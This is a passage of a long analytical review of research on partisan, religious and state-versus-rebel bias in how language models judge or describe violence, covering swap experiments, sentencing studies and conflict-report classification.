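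Only a few of the 40 actions involve force, including the capture of Venezuela's president and the deployment of troops in American cities. For these too, the models judged the long-run benefit to the United States, not whether the force was justified. An unjustified act, such as an assassination, could therefore still score well.

Swapping the labels would not fix the design. Models have learned from their training data who signed the Affordable Care Act, and a prompt that credits it to Trump is false. A researcher would need invented or very obscure actions that either party could plausibly have taken.

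Vasilyev's data are more useful as a warning about timing. Two runs of the same prompt on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for Claude and Gemini and by 0.55 for Mistral. From one day to the next, when the order of the items also changed, the difference grew by another 0.08 to 0.20. The services themselves also changed. On five days in mid-September, both Opus settings became markedly more neutral, with scores averaging about 2.0 points from zero instead of 2.8. The old behaviour returned on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Vasilyev could not find the cause. A researcher who tested left-wing attackers that week and right-wing attackers the next could have mistaken the change for a double standard. Both halves of a matched pair should therefore run on the same day, in mixed order.

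### Which side probably did it

*Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) does hold the deed fixed, but it asks about plausibility. It gave six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Mistral Large and Mistral Medium) pairs of nearly identical sentences that ascribe the same trait or deed to two rival parties or leaders, and asked, "Which sentence is more logically plausible?" It ran each question three times and balanced the order of the names. In the American comparisons between parties, Democrats received 600 positive associations and 43 negative ones, while Republicans received 48 positive and 580 negative.

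Those counts show the direction of the association but exaggerate its strength. If a model rates the Republican sentence more plausible by 51 to 49 and always picks the likelier option, it will pick the Republicans every time. The reported "bias rates" of 91.6% to 100% have a similar weakness because they depend on how often a model chooses consistently. A model asked to choose between two parties can score low only by refusing or giving inconsistent answers.

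Violence is also a small part of the benchmark. The biased answers were concentrated in the leadership qualities of integrity, competence and vision. In the one violent example Kumar and colleagues mention, the models linked the Communist Party of India (Marxist) with silencing whistleblowers through torture, which is the opposite direction from the American result. One example from another country doesn't establish a pattern, but it is a reason not to assume that the American result extends to violence.

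An association of this kind matters most when the perpetrator is unknown. If a user asks who probably burned down a party office, a model that rates wrongdoing by Republicans as more plausible may blame the right. When the text identifies the attacker, the association does not necessarily affect how the model judges the attack.

Models sometimes misidentify a known attacker's political side. After Charlie Kirk's killing, the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, asked several chatbots to name a recent assassination motivated by right-wing ideology. Its article *It Was a Fatal Right-Wing Terrorist Incident* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all named Kirk's murder, although Utah officials and charging documents describe the accused as left-leaning. The question makes this mistake more likely because it presupposes that a recent example exists, and Kirk's was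 the most prominent recent assassination.

ChatGPT listed Kirk's murder as an example of right-wing violence while noting that investigators had not confirmed a right-wing motive. When asked about left-wing assassinations, it found no clear recent case and noted that investigators had not confirmed a left-wing motive for Kirk's murder. It thus counted the murder under one label but not the other, although neither motive was confirmed. A proper experiment could test this difference with many events and identical wording. The Washington Free Beacon reported only a handful of answers and did not give the exact wording of both questions. Google could not reproduce Gemini's answer, and Perplexity gave a correct one after the site asked for comment.

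Its reporters also compared labels across events. Perplexity labeled the killing of Melissa Hortman, a Democratic politician in Minnesota, right-wing violence, but its answer about the attempts on Trump's life was that authorities had not clearly categorized them as left-wing. The evidence about motive differs between these attacks, so the contrast could reflect the evidence, the model's bias, or both. Answers to such questions are also unstable. For example, xAI's Grok has changed its answer about which side is more violent.

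### Extremist posts and hostile sentences

Companies also use language models to moderate what people write, and researchers have compared left-wing and right-wing content for longer in that setting. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research*, collected social media posts containing far-left or far-right keywords and labelled each by hand as extremist or not. They then measured how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced the labels under four kinds of prompt, ranging from a bare question to a professional definition of extremism. GPT-3.5 did better on the far-left posts and GPT-4 on the far-right ones.

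This result may arise because the far-left and far-right posts are different texts and one set was harder to classify, though people sometimes read it as a change of political sympathy between two versions of a model. Better performance also doesn't show whether a model is lenient or harsh towards one side. For example, given 100 extremist and 100 harmless far-left posts, a model that misses 40 of the extremist ones is lenient towards the far left and a model that flags 40 of the harmless ones is harsh towards it, yet both are right 80% of the time. A researcher looking for a double standard would have to report the two kinds of error separately for each side and, ideally, rewrite each post from the opposite side. Both models are also several generations old.

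David Rozado, who has tested many models for political bias, came closer to a swap in 2023. Rozado took hostile sentences, changed only the group they attacked, and ran them through OpenAI's moderation system, a separate program that flags hateful or threatening text. The system flagged the same sentence more often when it attacked liberals than when it attacked conservatives.

Rozado kept the wording fixed and changed the target, but did not specify the speaker's politics. In the design that crosses attackers with targets, this result is an effect of who the victim is. With a test built only from realistic cases, researchers could mistake that effect for harshness towards right-wing attackers.

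A later check, *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025), covers far more systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and the general models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the test material was 1.3 million generated sentences about 125 groups. Each sentence combines "all" or "some" with a group and a hateful phrase, and some add a weak or strong incitement to harm. Ideology is one of the ten categories of group, so the comparison covers political targets. The systems agreed most about race, gender and sexual orientation, and least about groups defined by education, interest or class.

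The seven systems could agree perfectly and still treat groups very unequally, for example if they all flagged insults to liberals but passed the same insults to conservatives. The main finding of Fasching and Lelkes therefore neither confirms nor overturns Rozado's. Their design is well suited to testing for unequal treatment, though, because it puts every group into the same sentences. A researcher would only need to compare how often each system flags sentences about left-wing and right-wing groups. Studying perpetrators would also require sentences that name a speaker.

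*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) tests how left-wing and right-wing personas affect the way models classify hate speech against political groups. In the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, left-wing personas flagged more content than right-wing ones, regardless of which side the content attacked. In two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, each persona was more sensitive to hate speech against its own side. Larger models can therefore reproduce partisan side-taking when they are assigned a side. Ordinary users don't assign one, so these results don't show whether chat models take a side by default.

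### How current models lean

By most measures they do lean left on policy, though by very different amounts. In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots. As Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026) explains, the newspaper adapted an earlier method of Stanford and Dartmouth researchers, asked for answers of 30 words with personalization switched off, and had journalists classify the arguments in each answer. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* gives the full split for four companies' models:

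| Model | Left-leaning arguments only | Both sides | Right-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* also lists DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gave exclusively left-leaning answers 70% of the time, and Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab built on what it calls conservative principles, which did so 50% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 30 questions, so Claude and Grok differ by a single answer in the first column. A limit of 30 words also leaves little room for a second point of view, although Gemini nearly always included one.

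The questions covered topics such as taxes on the wealthy, health care, campaign finance and trans rights, and none were about violence. The topic closest to crime was the death penalty, which GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against.

A study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business ranked the same companies in a different order. Democrats and Republicans rated the slant of models' answers, and they perceived OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning and Google's as the least, in line with the newspaper's test. But they ranked xAI's models second for left-leaning slant, and their ratings of DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The study and the newspaper's test used different questions and model versions. The study also measured people's impressions of the answers, whereas the newspaper counted the arguments in them.

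In November 2025, Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported on an Anthropic evaluation that gives a model the same task from opposing political sides and checks whether both requests get equally good help. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, it used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with AI models as graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The prompts in each pair differ in the political side of the user's request, and no attacker appears in them. A model can score high and still have a clear lean, because it can write equally good essays for both sides but argue for one of them when a user simply asks a question.

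An apparent political lean may also reflect some other difference between the cases compared. In *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, Peterson (2024) told six models about plans such as promoting a news outlet on social media and recorded whether they praised or criticized the user. On a simple count, the models were less favourable to right-leaning outlets. But outlets at both extremes had lower trustworthiness ratings, and the sample contained slightly more outlets on the far right than on the far left. After Peterson adjusted for those ratings, ideology had no significant effect in three of the six models and a fairly small one in the others. The models date from June 2024, and the adjustment depends on the trustworthiness raters having been impartial. Judgments of violence could be confounded in the same way if, for example, a model judges a right-wing attacker more harshly because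 it associates right-wing attackers with being better armed.

The lean seems to be present before post-training, at least in what models find easy to predict. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words that actually come next. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$ it is

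$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

Across 37 languages, ten models predicted texts by far-right and nationalist parties less well (with higher perplexity) than texts by social-democratic ones. Results were closely related before and after instruction training, so Lerner and Yvon attribute the difference to pre-training. However, a model may predict a party's manifesto poorly because it has seen few similar texts, and its perplexity on the manifesto does not show how severely it would judge that party's supporters for arson.

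### From a lean on policy to a verdict on violence

A model whose answers favor higher taxes on the rich will not necessarily judge left-wing arsonists more leniently than right-wing ones. The political lean in its answers would have to carry over from survey questions to concrete decisions, from economics to crime, and from crime in general to the crimes of one side, and the evidence for each of these steps is weak.

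In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voting questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with the left, and for eight flagship models the correlation between how far right a party stood and how much the model agreed with it averaged −0.77. Barmettler then gave the same eight models the government's summaries of 48 real Swiss referendum proposals and had them vote on each. The average correlation was +0.34, and most models agreed most with centrist or centre-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

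Grok 4.20 rejected 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large rejected 40, both at similar rates whether a yes vote would have been progressive or conservative. Grok would therefore have looked right-wing if it had been tested only on progressive proposals.

Memorization is another possible explanation that Barmettler's experiment does not rule out. Each prompt gave the title and date of the vote, and GPT-5.4's answers matched the actual outcome in 47 of 48 cases. The model may have recalled some results instead of evaluating the proposals, which would make it look centrist if centrist parties are usually on the winning side. In either case, the questionnaire poorly predicted the models' later choices.

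A model's political lean on economics also does not imply the same lean on crime. Barmettler cites 2024 work by Ceron and colleagues, who found that models leaned left on the environment and welfare but right on law and order. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), Mistral Large took liberal positions on health care, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing, while GPT-4o's positions were close to those of a strong Democrat on nearly every issue.

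The same study's results can be used to estimate how many of a model's answers go against its overall lean. The study coded each of a model's 46 survey answers as +1 (conservative) or −1 (liberal) and took the variance. Every squared answer equals 1, so if the answers have mean $m$, the variance is $1-m^2$. The models' average variance was 0.60. A model with exactly that variance has $|m| = \sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$, so about 82% of its answers fall on one side and 18%, or roughly 8 of the 46, on the other. Such a model is as consistent as a strongly partisan American voter, but its views on violence could still be among those eight answers.

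Now suppose that the lean does reach crime. It may change how severe the model is with everybody. Wu found this with simulated jurors: conservative jurors gave higher severity scores than neutral ones, and neutral jurors higher scores than liberal ones. An objection to the death penalty works in the same way, since it spares left-wing and right-wing murderers alike. Write the verdict on act $i$ by a perpetrator of side $A$ as

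$$v_{iA} = s_i + h + b_A$$

where $s_i$ is the gravity of the act, $h$ the model's general harshness, and $b_A$ whatever it adds because of the perpetrator's side. In the signed gap between right-wing and left-wing perpetrators both $s_i$ and $h$ cancel, which leaves $G = b_R - b_L$. A questionnaire about prisons or policing may tell a researcher something about $h$, but $h$ has no effect on the gap. The simple sum does leave out one possibility, that a model grows harsher only with certain acts, such as attacks on the police. In that case the two sides would still get equal verdicts on equal acts, but real attackers from the two sides would not, because they choose different targets.

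The remaining term, $b_A$, is the double standard itself, and the best evidence on it comes from studies of people. In Phillips and colleagues' release experiment, favouritism was associated with hostility to the other party. The corresponding measure for models would be hostility to people on the other side. Policy questionnaires about taxes or abortion do not capture this, because a person can want higher taxes without disliking those who oppose them.

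Persona experiments on hate speech are the best reason to take seriously the possibility that a model's default political lean affects its judgments of violence. In those experiments, a larger model assigned a political identity became more protective of its own side. If a default lean works like a weaker version of an assigned identity, a left-leaning model would judge attacks on the left more severely, and perhaps attacks by the right as well, but nobody has tested this.

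The test would have to be large. Suppose that a model's yes-or-no verdicts have a gap $\delta$ of 2.4 percentage points, the partisan gap in Phillips and colleagues' jail decisions, and that its verdicts differ within a share $\psi$ of matched pairs. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap with McNemar's test at the usual 5% threshold, the number of independent pairs needed is approximately

$$N \approx \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\big)^2}{\delta^2}$$

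With $\psi = 0.21$, the flip rate in the invented arson example, and $\delta = 0.024$, the experiment would need about 2,900 pairs. With 200 pairs, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more, so it would probably miss the bias of a model as partisan as the average American respondent. Averaging severity scores over repeated runs would reduce the number of pairs needed, provided typical verdicts aren't near either end of the scale.

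## Muslim, Christian and secular perpetrators

Researchers have tested language models for religious bias about violence since 2021, longer than they have tested for partisan bias. Most of these experiments record what a model writes about a Muslim, a Christian or a Hindu who has not committed any violence. Very few test how a model judges an attack by a member of one of these religions.

### "Two Muslims walked into a"

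GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was pre-trained but not post-trained, so it continued whatever text a user typed. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave it "Two Muslims walked into a", which sounds like the start of a joke, and collected 100 completions. Sixty-six contained a word from their list of violent terms, which included "shooting", "bomb", "kill" and "terrorist". When they replaced "Muslims" with "Christians", the figure was between 13% and 15%. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) reports a range of 5% to 15% for all the non-Muslim groups in that test. The 95% confidence interval for the Muslim figure is about 57% to 75%, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

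GPT-3 also associated Muslims with violence in two other tests. Abid and colleagues asked it to finish the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to", and it answered "terrorist" or a closely related word in 23 of 100 runs. It did not give any other group a single stereotyped noun as often. "Jewish" led to "money" in 5% of runs. They also trained GPT-3 to turn short photo captions into longer stories about the people pictured, and found that some stories became violent when the caption mentioned a headscarf.

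Abid and colleagues then tried to lower the rate of violent completions by putting a compliment first, as in "Muslims are hard-working. Two Muslims walked into a". Across 50 positive adjectives and 500 prompts, the rate fell from 66% to 46%. In a further 120 prompts using the six most effective adjectives, it fell to 20%. They point out that this is still above the figure for Christians, but the difference is five points, with a standard error of about five points at these sample sizes, so the two rates are statistically indistinguishable.

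The compliments seem to have worked mainly by changing the subject of the stories. "Luxurious" had a significant effect because the stories turned to restaurant bills and expensive whisky, although even then one of the published examples has two Muslims rob a bank. "Calm" had no significant effect, even though it is close to the opposite of "violent".

In another of those examples, two Muslims order "two shots of vodka", which the rule, applied literally, would count as violent because the word list includes "shot". It would also count "tax" and "relax", because the list includes "ax" and accepts partial matches. A more serious problem is that a list of words cannot distinguish attackers from victims. GPT-3 also produced violent completions when the prompt had the two Muslims walk into a mosque to worship peacefully, and a story about a gunman who shoots worshippers would count the same as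 one about worshippers who shoot someone.

### Labels and names

OpenAI then retrained GPT-3 using people's ratings of its answers, partly to reduce toxic text, and called the result InstructGPT. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022) repeated the experiment on the new model in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*. They preregistered the study, recording their plan before collecting the data.

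They also read the violent completions themselves and counted only those in which the person named in the prompt clearly committed a crime. This excluded the 27% in which that person was not the perpetrator and the 16% in which it was unclear whether the act was a crime. If the same shares applied to GPT-3 and did not overlap, its rate would fall from 66% to about 38% for Muslims and from 15% to about 9% for Christians, so it would still be higher for Muslims, but by less.

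Hemmatian and Varshney identified the person in each prompt by a group label ("A Muslim walked into a"), an invented name common in the religion ("Ayman Elamin walked into a"), or the name of a real male celebrity who publicly belongs to it. The table shows how many completions contained a crime by that person, with percentages calculated from the sizes of the experiments.

| How the prompt introduces the person | Muslim | Christian | Hindu |
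|---|---|---|---|
| Group label | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Common name | 18 of 160 (11.3%) | 8 of 160 (5.0%) | 4 of 160 (2.5%) |
| Celebrity's name | 9 of 160 (5.6%) | 1 of 160 (0.6%) | 4 of 160 (2.5%) |

In the first row, retraining seems to have removed nearly all the violent completions. Hemmatian and Varshney report a mean of 0.03 for Muslims (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.05) and zero for the other two religions, though zero in 200 completions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. If religion made no difference, there would be about a 0.4% chance that all five violent completions would have been about Muslims, so a small bias probably remained.

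Much of the violence returned when prompts used common names instead of religious labels. Across the three religions, the rate rose from 5 in 600 to 30 in 480, more than sevenfold, although no prompt in the second row mentions a religion. An explicit association links the word "Muslim" to violence, while a name-based association takes an extra step, in which the model connects "Ayman Elamin" with Islam and then continues with the kind of story it has learned to associate with Muslims. InstructGPT clearly did connect names with religions. A simple statistical classifier could identify the religion from the text of a completion almost as well when the prompt gave a common name as when it gave the label. Hemmatian and Varshney suggest that retraining may have concentrated on the words for religious groups and left the associations through names in place.

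In the second row, names raised the rate for every group, probably because a full name followed by "walked into a" resembles the first line of a crime report, whereas "A Christian walked into a" resembles a joke. Whether names exposed a stronger bias depends on the measure. The gap between Muslims and Christians grew from 2.5 to 6.3 percentage points, but the Muslim rate was only a little over twice the Christian rate, compared with more than four times in GPT-3.

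Names also signal ethnic origin. A researcher could separate ethnic origin from religion by stating the religion alongside the name, so that Ayman Elamin and James Smith are each Muslim in one prompt and Christian in another. If violence in the model's output varied with the name but not with the stated religion, "anti-Muslim bias" would be the wrong description of the result.

The total fell to 14 in 480 for celebrities. The model sometimes used what it had learned about the person, such as a television correspondent's job. At other times it followed the stereotype. In one case it correctly identified a man as a journalist but wrote that he carried a bomb into a hospital in Gaza.

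The kind of violence also differed by religion. Terrorism appeared in 13 of the violent completions about Muslims and bombs in 8, but neither appeared in any completion about a Christian or a Hindu. Armed robbery was almost evenly spread, with 4 cases for Muslims and 3 each for Christians and Hindus. A total count of violent completions hides this difference, which matters if a model is later used to classify whether an act was terrorism.

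A year later, *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) extended the comparison to ChatGPT. When prompts used group labels, ChatGPT's bias was many times stronger than InstructGPT's, so much of the earlier improvement over the original GPT-3 had been lost. ChatGPT's bias was still weaker than GPT-3's, partly because the later studies defined violence more strictly. The paper's summary says the bias was stronger regardless of how the prompt introduced the person, but its results section reports that with common names, ChatGPT's rate of violent completions was comparable to InstructGPT's. The increase therefore came mainly from prompts that named the group explicitly.

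Raters also checked the completions that the word list had flagged. Their agreement averaged 0.72, where 1 is perfect, which is respectable, but the ratings of individual completions are still open to dispute. Hemmatian and colleagues counted a completion as violent if at least one rater judged it so, which raises all the rates somewhat.

### Imagining violence and judging it

All these experiments measure what a model produces when it reads about a member of a religion. A swap experiment measures how harshly the model judges a violent act that the text has already described. Studies of religious bias often treat the first result as if it settled the second, but the two can differ. A model could write violent stories about Muslims and still give a Muslim and a Christian arsonist the same severity score for the same fire. A model that has learned never to write such stories could still call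 the Muslim's fire terrorism and attribute the Christian's to a mental breakdown.

Recent research still mostly concerns what language models imagine. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), a study of financial advice, calls the literature on religious bias scant and lists work from 2025 that still finds models linking Islam with violence and terrorism. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) cites a survey from the same year that also finds little research on religion. The paper also describes an experiment in which Llama and Mistral models refused questions about Judaism and Islam much more often. Such refusals can hide a bias if researchers count them as peaceful answers.

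Some tests do include an atheist but ask the model to guess who intended violence. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which examines whether models accurately explain their own answers, includes a question about a Muslim with a pocket knife and an atheist with a suspicious device, both stopped by airport security. The model must choose which of them was probably going to hijack a plane, or answer that nobody can tell. Answering "the Muslim" would reveal a stereotype, but the question doesn't test how the model judges an act of violence, because no hijacking has taken place.

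*Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs* (2025) examines models' internal activity using sparse autoencoders, which break it into many separate features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. For five open models, the paper took the features most closely related to each religion and measured what share of the texts that activated them concerned crime. Islam had the highest share in three models, all from Google's Gemma family, and Hinduism in the other two. Most of the differences were small; in the smallest Gemma model, for example, the share was 2.02% for Islam and 1.87% for Christianity. The study measures an association, and its table of religions has no secular group.

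What a model imagines can nevertheless affect its judgment when a description leaves something out. Suppose the text says that a man drove a van into a crowd but gives no motive. The model may fill in terrorism for one driver and illness for another. Let $p_g$ be the probability it gives to a terrorist motive when the driver belongs to group $g$, $s_T$ its severity score for a terrorist attack, $s_0$ its score for the same deaths without that motive, and $b_g$ whatever it adds purely because of the group. Its average verdict is then

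$$v_g = p_g\,s_T + (1-p_g)\,s_0 + b_g$$

and the signed gap between a Muslim driver ($M$) and a Christian one ($C$) is

$$v_M - v_C = (p_M-p_C)(s_T-s_0) + (b_M-b_C)$$

If the two probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3, and the scores were 9 with the motive and 7 without it, the first term alone would produce a gap of 0.8 points. The Muslim driver would then get a worse score even if the model judged Muslim and Christian terrorists identically. When the text states the motive, both probabilities move close to 1 or both move close to 0, and the first term nearly disappears. Researchers can therefore run every matched pair with and without a stated motive to estimate how much of a gap comes from the motive the model assumes and how much comes from a double standard.

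Verdicts on motive, such as a choice between terrorism and mental illness, measure $p_g$ directly. Psychologists have put this kind of question to people. *Muslim = Terrorist?* (2022) varied whether a mass shooter had a German or an Arabic name. In an experiment described in Goldsmiths' *Research suggests anti-Muslim bias in descriptions of mass killings*, British readers rated a bomb plot 5.87 out of 7 as terrorism when the plotter was Muslim and 3.8 when he was Christian.

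As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested how language models judge a secular or atheist perpetrator of political violence, whether on severity, motive or the choice between terrorism and mental illness. The closest studies each lack at least one essential part of such a test.

### Sentencing an atheist

The closest study, *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), is about ordinary crime. It gave each model real criminal cases from Chinese courts and told it to act as a judge and return a sentence in months. The study then changed one statement in the case file to read "Defendant is a Muslim", "a Christian", "a Buddhist" or "an atheist", and tested each version separately. The models therefore judged the same act each time, and the atheist version provides a secular comparison.

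To measure the effect they used a regression that compares versions of the same case:

$$\ln(\text{sentence}+1) = \gamma + \alpha_M\,\text{Muslim} + \alpha_C\,\text{Christian} + \alpha_B\,\text{Buddhist} + \text{case effect} + \varepsilon$$

Each religion's variable is 1 if the defendant belongs to that religion and 0 otherwise. The case effect absorbs everything that stays the same across versions of a case, such as the seriousness of the crime. The coefficient $\alpha_M$ is approximately the proportional difference between a Muslim's sentence and an atheist's.

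The effects of the defendant's religion were small and went in both directions. GLM-4 Flash, a Chinese model, gave Muslims sentences about 1.1% longer than it gave atheists, which is about three weeks on a five-year sentence. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave Muslims sentences about 2.2% longer (six weeks), and LFM 7B, a small American model, gave them sentences about 5% shorter (three months). GLM-4, Gemini Flash 1.5 and Mistral Small 3 showed no significant effect. For comparison, the models' sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average.

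Hu and colleagues list effects that pass a 10% significance threshold. The main analysis compares three religions with atheism in each of 15 models, and four or five of these 45 comparisons would pass by chance alone. The results for GLM-4 Flash and Phi-4 could easily be due to chance. The result for LFM 7B is harder to dismiss because the model also gave shorter sentences to Buddhists and Christians, and the Christian result would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. LFM 7B was harshest on the atheist, but a study that compared only Muslims with Christians would have missed this and found a difference of about 2%.

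Phi-4 gave longer sentences when the victim was religious than when the victim was an atheist, by about 4% for Muslim victims and about 5% for Christian and Buddhist victims. The model may give less weight to harm against atheists. It may also infer a religious motive whenever a case file mentions that the victim was a believer, which would be another case of an imagined detail affecting its judgment.

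Gemini Flash 1.5, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral NeMo gave defendants from ethnic minorities sentences 10% to 13% shorter than those of Han Chinese defendants, but showed no significant effect of the defendant's religion. Hu and colleagues stated the religion in a separate sentence. If they had signalled Islam through names, which in China often suggest an ethnic minority too, they could have mistaken leniency towards minorities for a preference for Muslims.

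These results may not extend to political violence. The cases are ordinary crimes under Chinese law, and atheism is less remarkable in a Chinese court than in many others. None involves a manifesto, a mosque or a party office, the details most likely to trigger a model's associations with religious terrorism. The models date from January 2024 to January 2025. Newer ones were no less biased than older ones, but a one-year range is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

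### The models of 2026

In Wu's experiment, simulated jurors played by models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were generally more lenient towards defendants whose backgrounds resembled their own and harsher towards those with opposite backgrounds. But the experiment cannot isolate the effect of religion, because the defendant's whole background changes at once. *Poli-Bias* tests the relevant kind of verdict but swaps countries rather than religions.

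*MIRAGE* has the most useful design for the missing experiment. Each prompt has Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu and secular versions that differ in a single word or phrase. Annotators discarded prompts in which the swap sounded unnatural or changed the topic, and an automatic filter removed scenarios whose other details already implied a religion. The paper states that its numerical results are placeholders, so its numbers, including those in the abstract, are not evidence about any model.

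In part of *MIRAGE*, the model goes beyond imagining and uses a case file and a set of rules to make a decision, such as whether to remove a post or approve a loan, or how to rank a job applicant. The evidence is deliberately ambiguous, so an impartial model could reasonably decide either way, but a consistent difference between versions of a case must come from the religion. None of these decisions concerns an attack, but a researcher could adapt the design by replacing the loan application with a police report, the rules with a legal definition of terrorism, and the decision with a choice of charge. The main result should then be the signed gap, which *MIRAGE* includes only as a supplement to the absolute gap.

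*MIRAGE* also tests the same prompt with no article before it, or with neutral news, old reports of conflict, or reports from the past month. This setup fits current use, since chat models now often search the news before they answer. The same method could show whether a model judges a Muslim arsonist more harshly in the week after an unrelated Islamist attack. The models named in the paper, such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, were no longer current when it appeared in June 2026, so the experiment would need newer ones.

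The secular version needs careful wording, because "a secular man" is an unusual phrase and "an atheist" names a conviction that some people dislike. Models of 2026 do not appear to treat atheism as neutral. Israelsen and colleagues told 20 models, among them Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20, that the user had belonged to one group for life and now felt drawn to another. They tested every ordered pair of 14 groups, so a model with no preference would encourage a Catholic to become an atheist as warmly as the reverse. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its scores on a sample of 28 answers closely matched those of six people.

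On average the models favoured Catholicism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í faith. They mainly disfavoured atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses, and neither branch of Islam in the study was among these groups. Grok 4.20 showed the strongest preferences. Israelsen and colleagues do not call these differences bias, because religions differ in how readily they accept converts and what they demand of them. Giving advice about changing religion is also very different from judging a bombing. But if a model somewhat disfavours atheism, it might judge both Muslim and atheist attackers more harshly than others, and a comparison between the two could then show no gap.

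The experiment also needs a version that mentions no religion, for the same reason that Zyla needed a neutral description of the victim. The model may still infer a religion for the attacker. A researcher can check for this by asking the model, in a separate conversation, what religion the attacker probably had.

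## Government forces and armed groups

Soldiers and rebels are harder to swap in a test prompt than Muslims and Christians, because the perpetrator's identity can change what the act is. Police officers who lock a man up may be arresting him, while militiamen who do the same have probably kidnapped him. If a model uses different words for the two, the difference may reflect a bias toward the state or just the meanings of the words. Whether states have a moral right to use force that armed groups lack is a separate question.

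Most of the direct evidence comes from Muki and Owolabi, whose reports describe two conflicts. Nigeria has fought the Islamist movement Boko Haram since 2009. In Cameroon, protests in the English-speaking regions in 2016 grew into an armed campaign for secession.

### The task and the measures

The reports are short notes from 2020 to 2024, such as "Military forces clashed with separatist fighters in Belo, resulting in casualties on both sides." Each model had to sort every note into one of six categories: battles, violence against civilians, explosions and other remote violence, protests, riots, and "strategic developments", which covers events such as looting, curfews and important arrests. The label chosen by ACLED's human coders counted as correct.

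Four of the models were small and general-purpose: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They are far smaller than the chat models most people use, and Muki and Owolabi chose them because they are quick and cheap to run. The researchers had trained the other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, on 81,104 reports of African conflicts. These specialized models agreed with the coders on about 97% of the Nigerian reports and 94% to 96% of the Cameroonian ones. The general models agreed on 65% to 79% in Nigeria and 62% to 70% in Cameroon.

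The paper uses three measures of fairness. Let $\hat{y}=V$ mean that the model applies the label "violence against civilians", $y=V$ that the coders did, and let $S$ and $N$ stand for reports about state and non-state actors. The overall gap compares how often the model uses the label at all:

$$P(\hat{y}=V\mid S)-P(\hat{y}=V\mid N)$$

The recognition gap counts only reports in which the coders found violence against civilians, and the false-alarm gap counts only reports in which they did not:

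$$P(\hat{y}=V\mid y=V,S)-P(\hat{y}=V\mid y=V,N)$$

$$P(\hat{y}=V\mid y\neq V,S)-P(\hat{y}=V\mid y\neq V,N)$$

The table gives the results in percentage points. A negative number always means that the model applied the label less often to state actors. An asterisk marks a recognition or false-alarm gap that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

| Model | Nigeria: overall | Nigeria: recognition | Nigeria: false alarms | Cameroon: overall | Cameroon: recognition | Cameroon: false alarms |
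|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −18.2 | −1.2 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −0.7 | +2.9 |
| Llama | −36.4 | 0.0 | −17.7* | −11.2 | −3.3* | −4.8 |
| Mistral | −32.3 | −22.5* | −5.3* | −16.4 | +2.9 | −14.5* |
| OLMo | −32.7 | −12.5* | −7.3* | −10.2 | +8.9* | −8.3* |
| AfroConfliBERT | −30.7 | −4.0 | −0.6 | −5.8 | −1.0 | +8.4* |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | −31.7 | −6.6* | −0.8 | −11.6 | −3.8 | +1.3 |

### How much of the gap is in the events

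As explained in the first section, the state and non-state reports from Nigeria describe different events, although Muki and Owolabi say the overall gap there, which reaches 36 points, arises "in identical tactical contexts". AfroConfliBERT also made too few errors to account for most of its gap.

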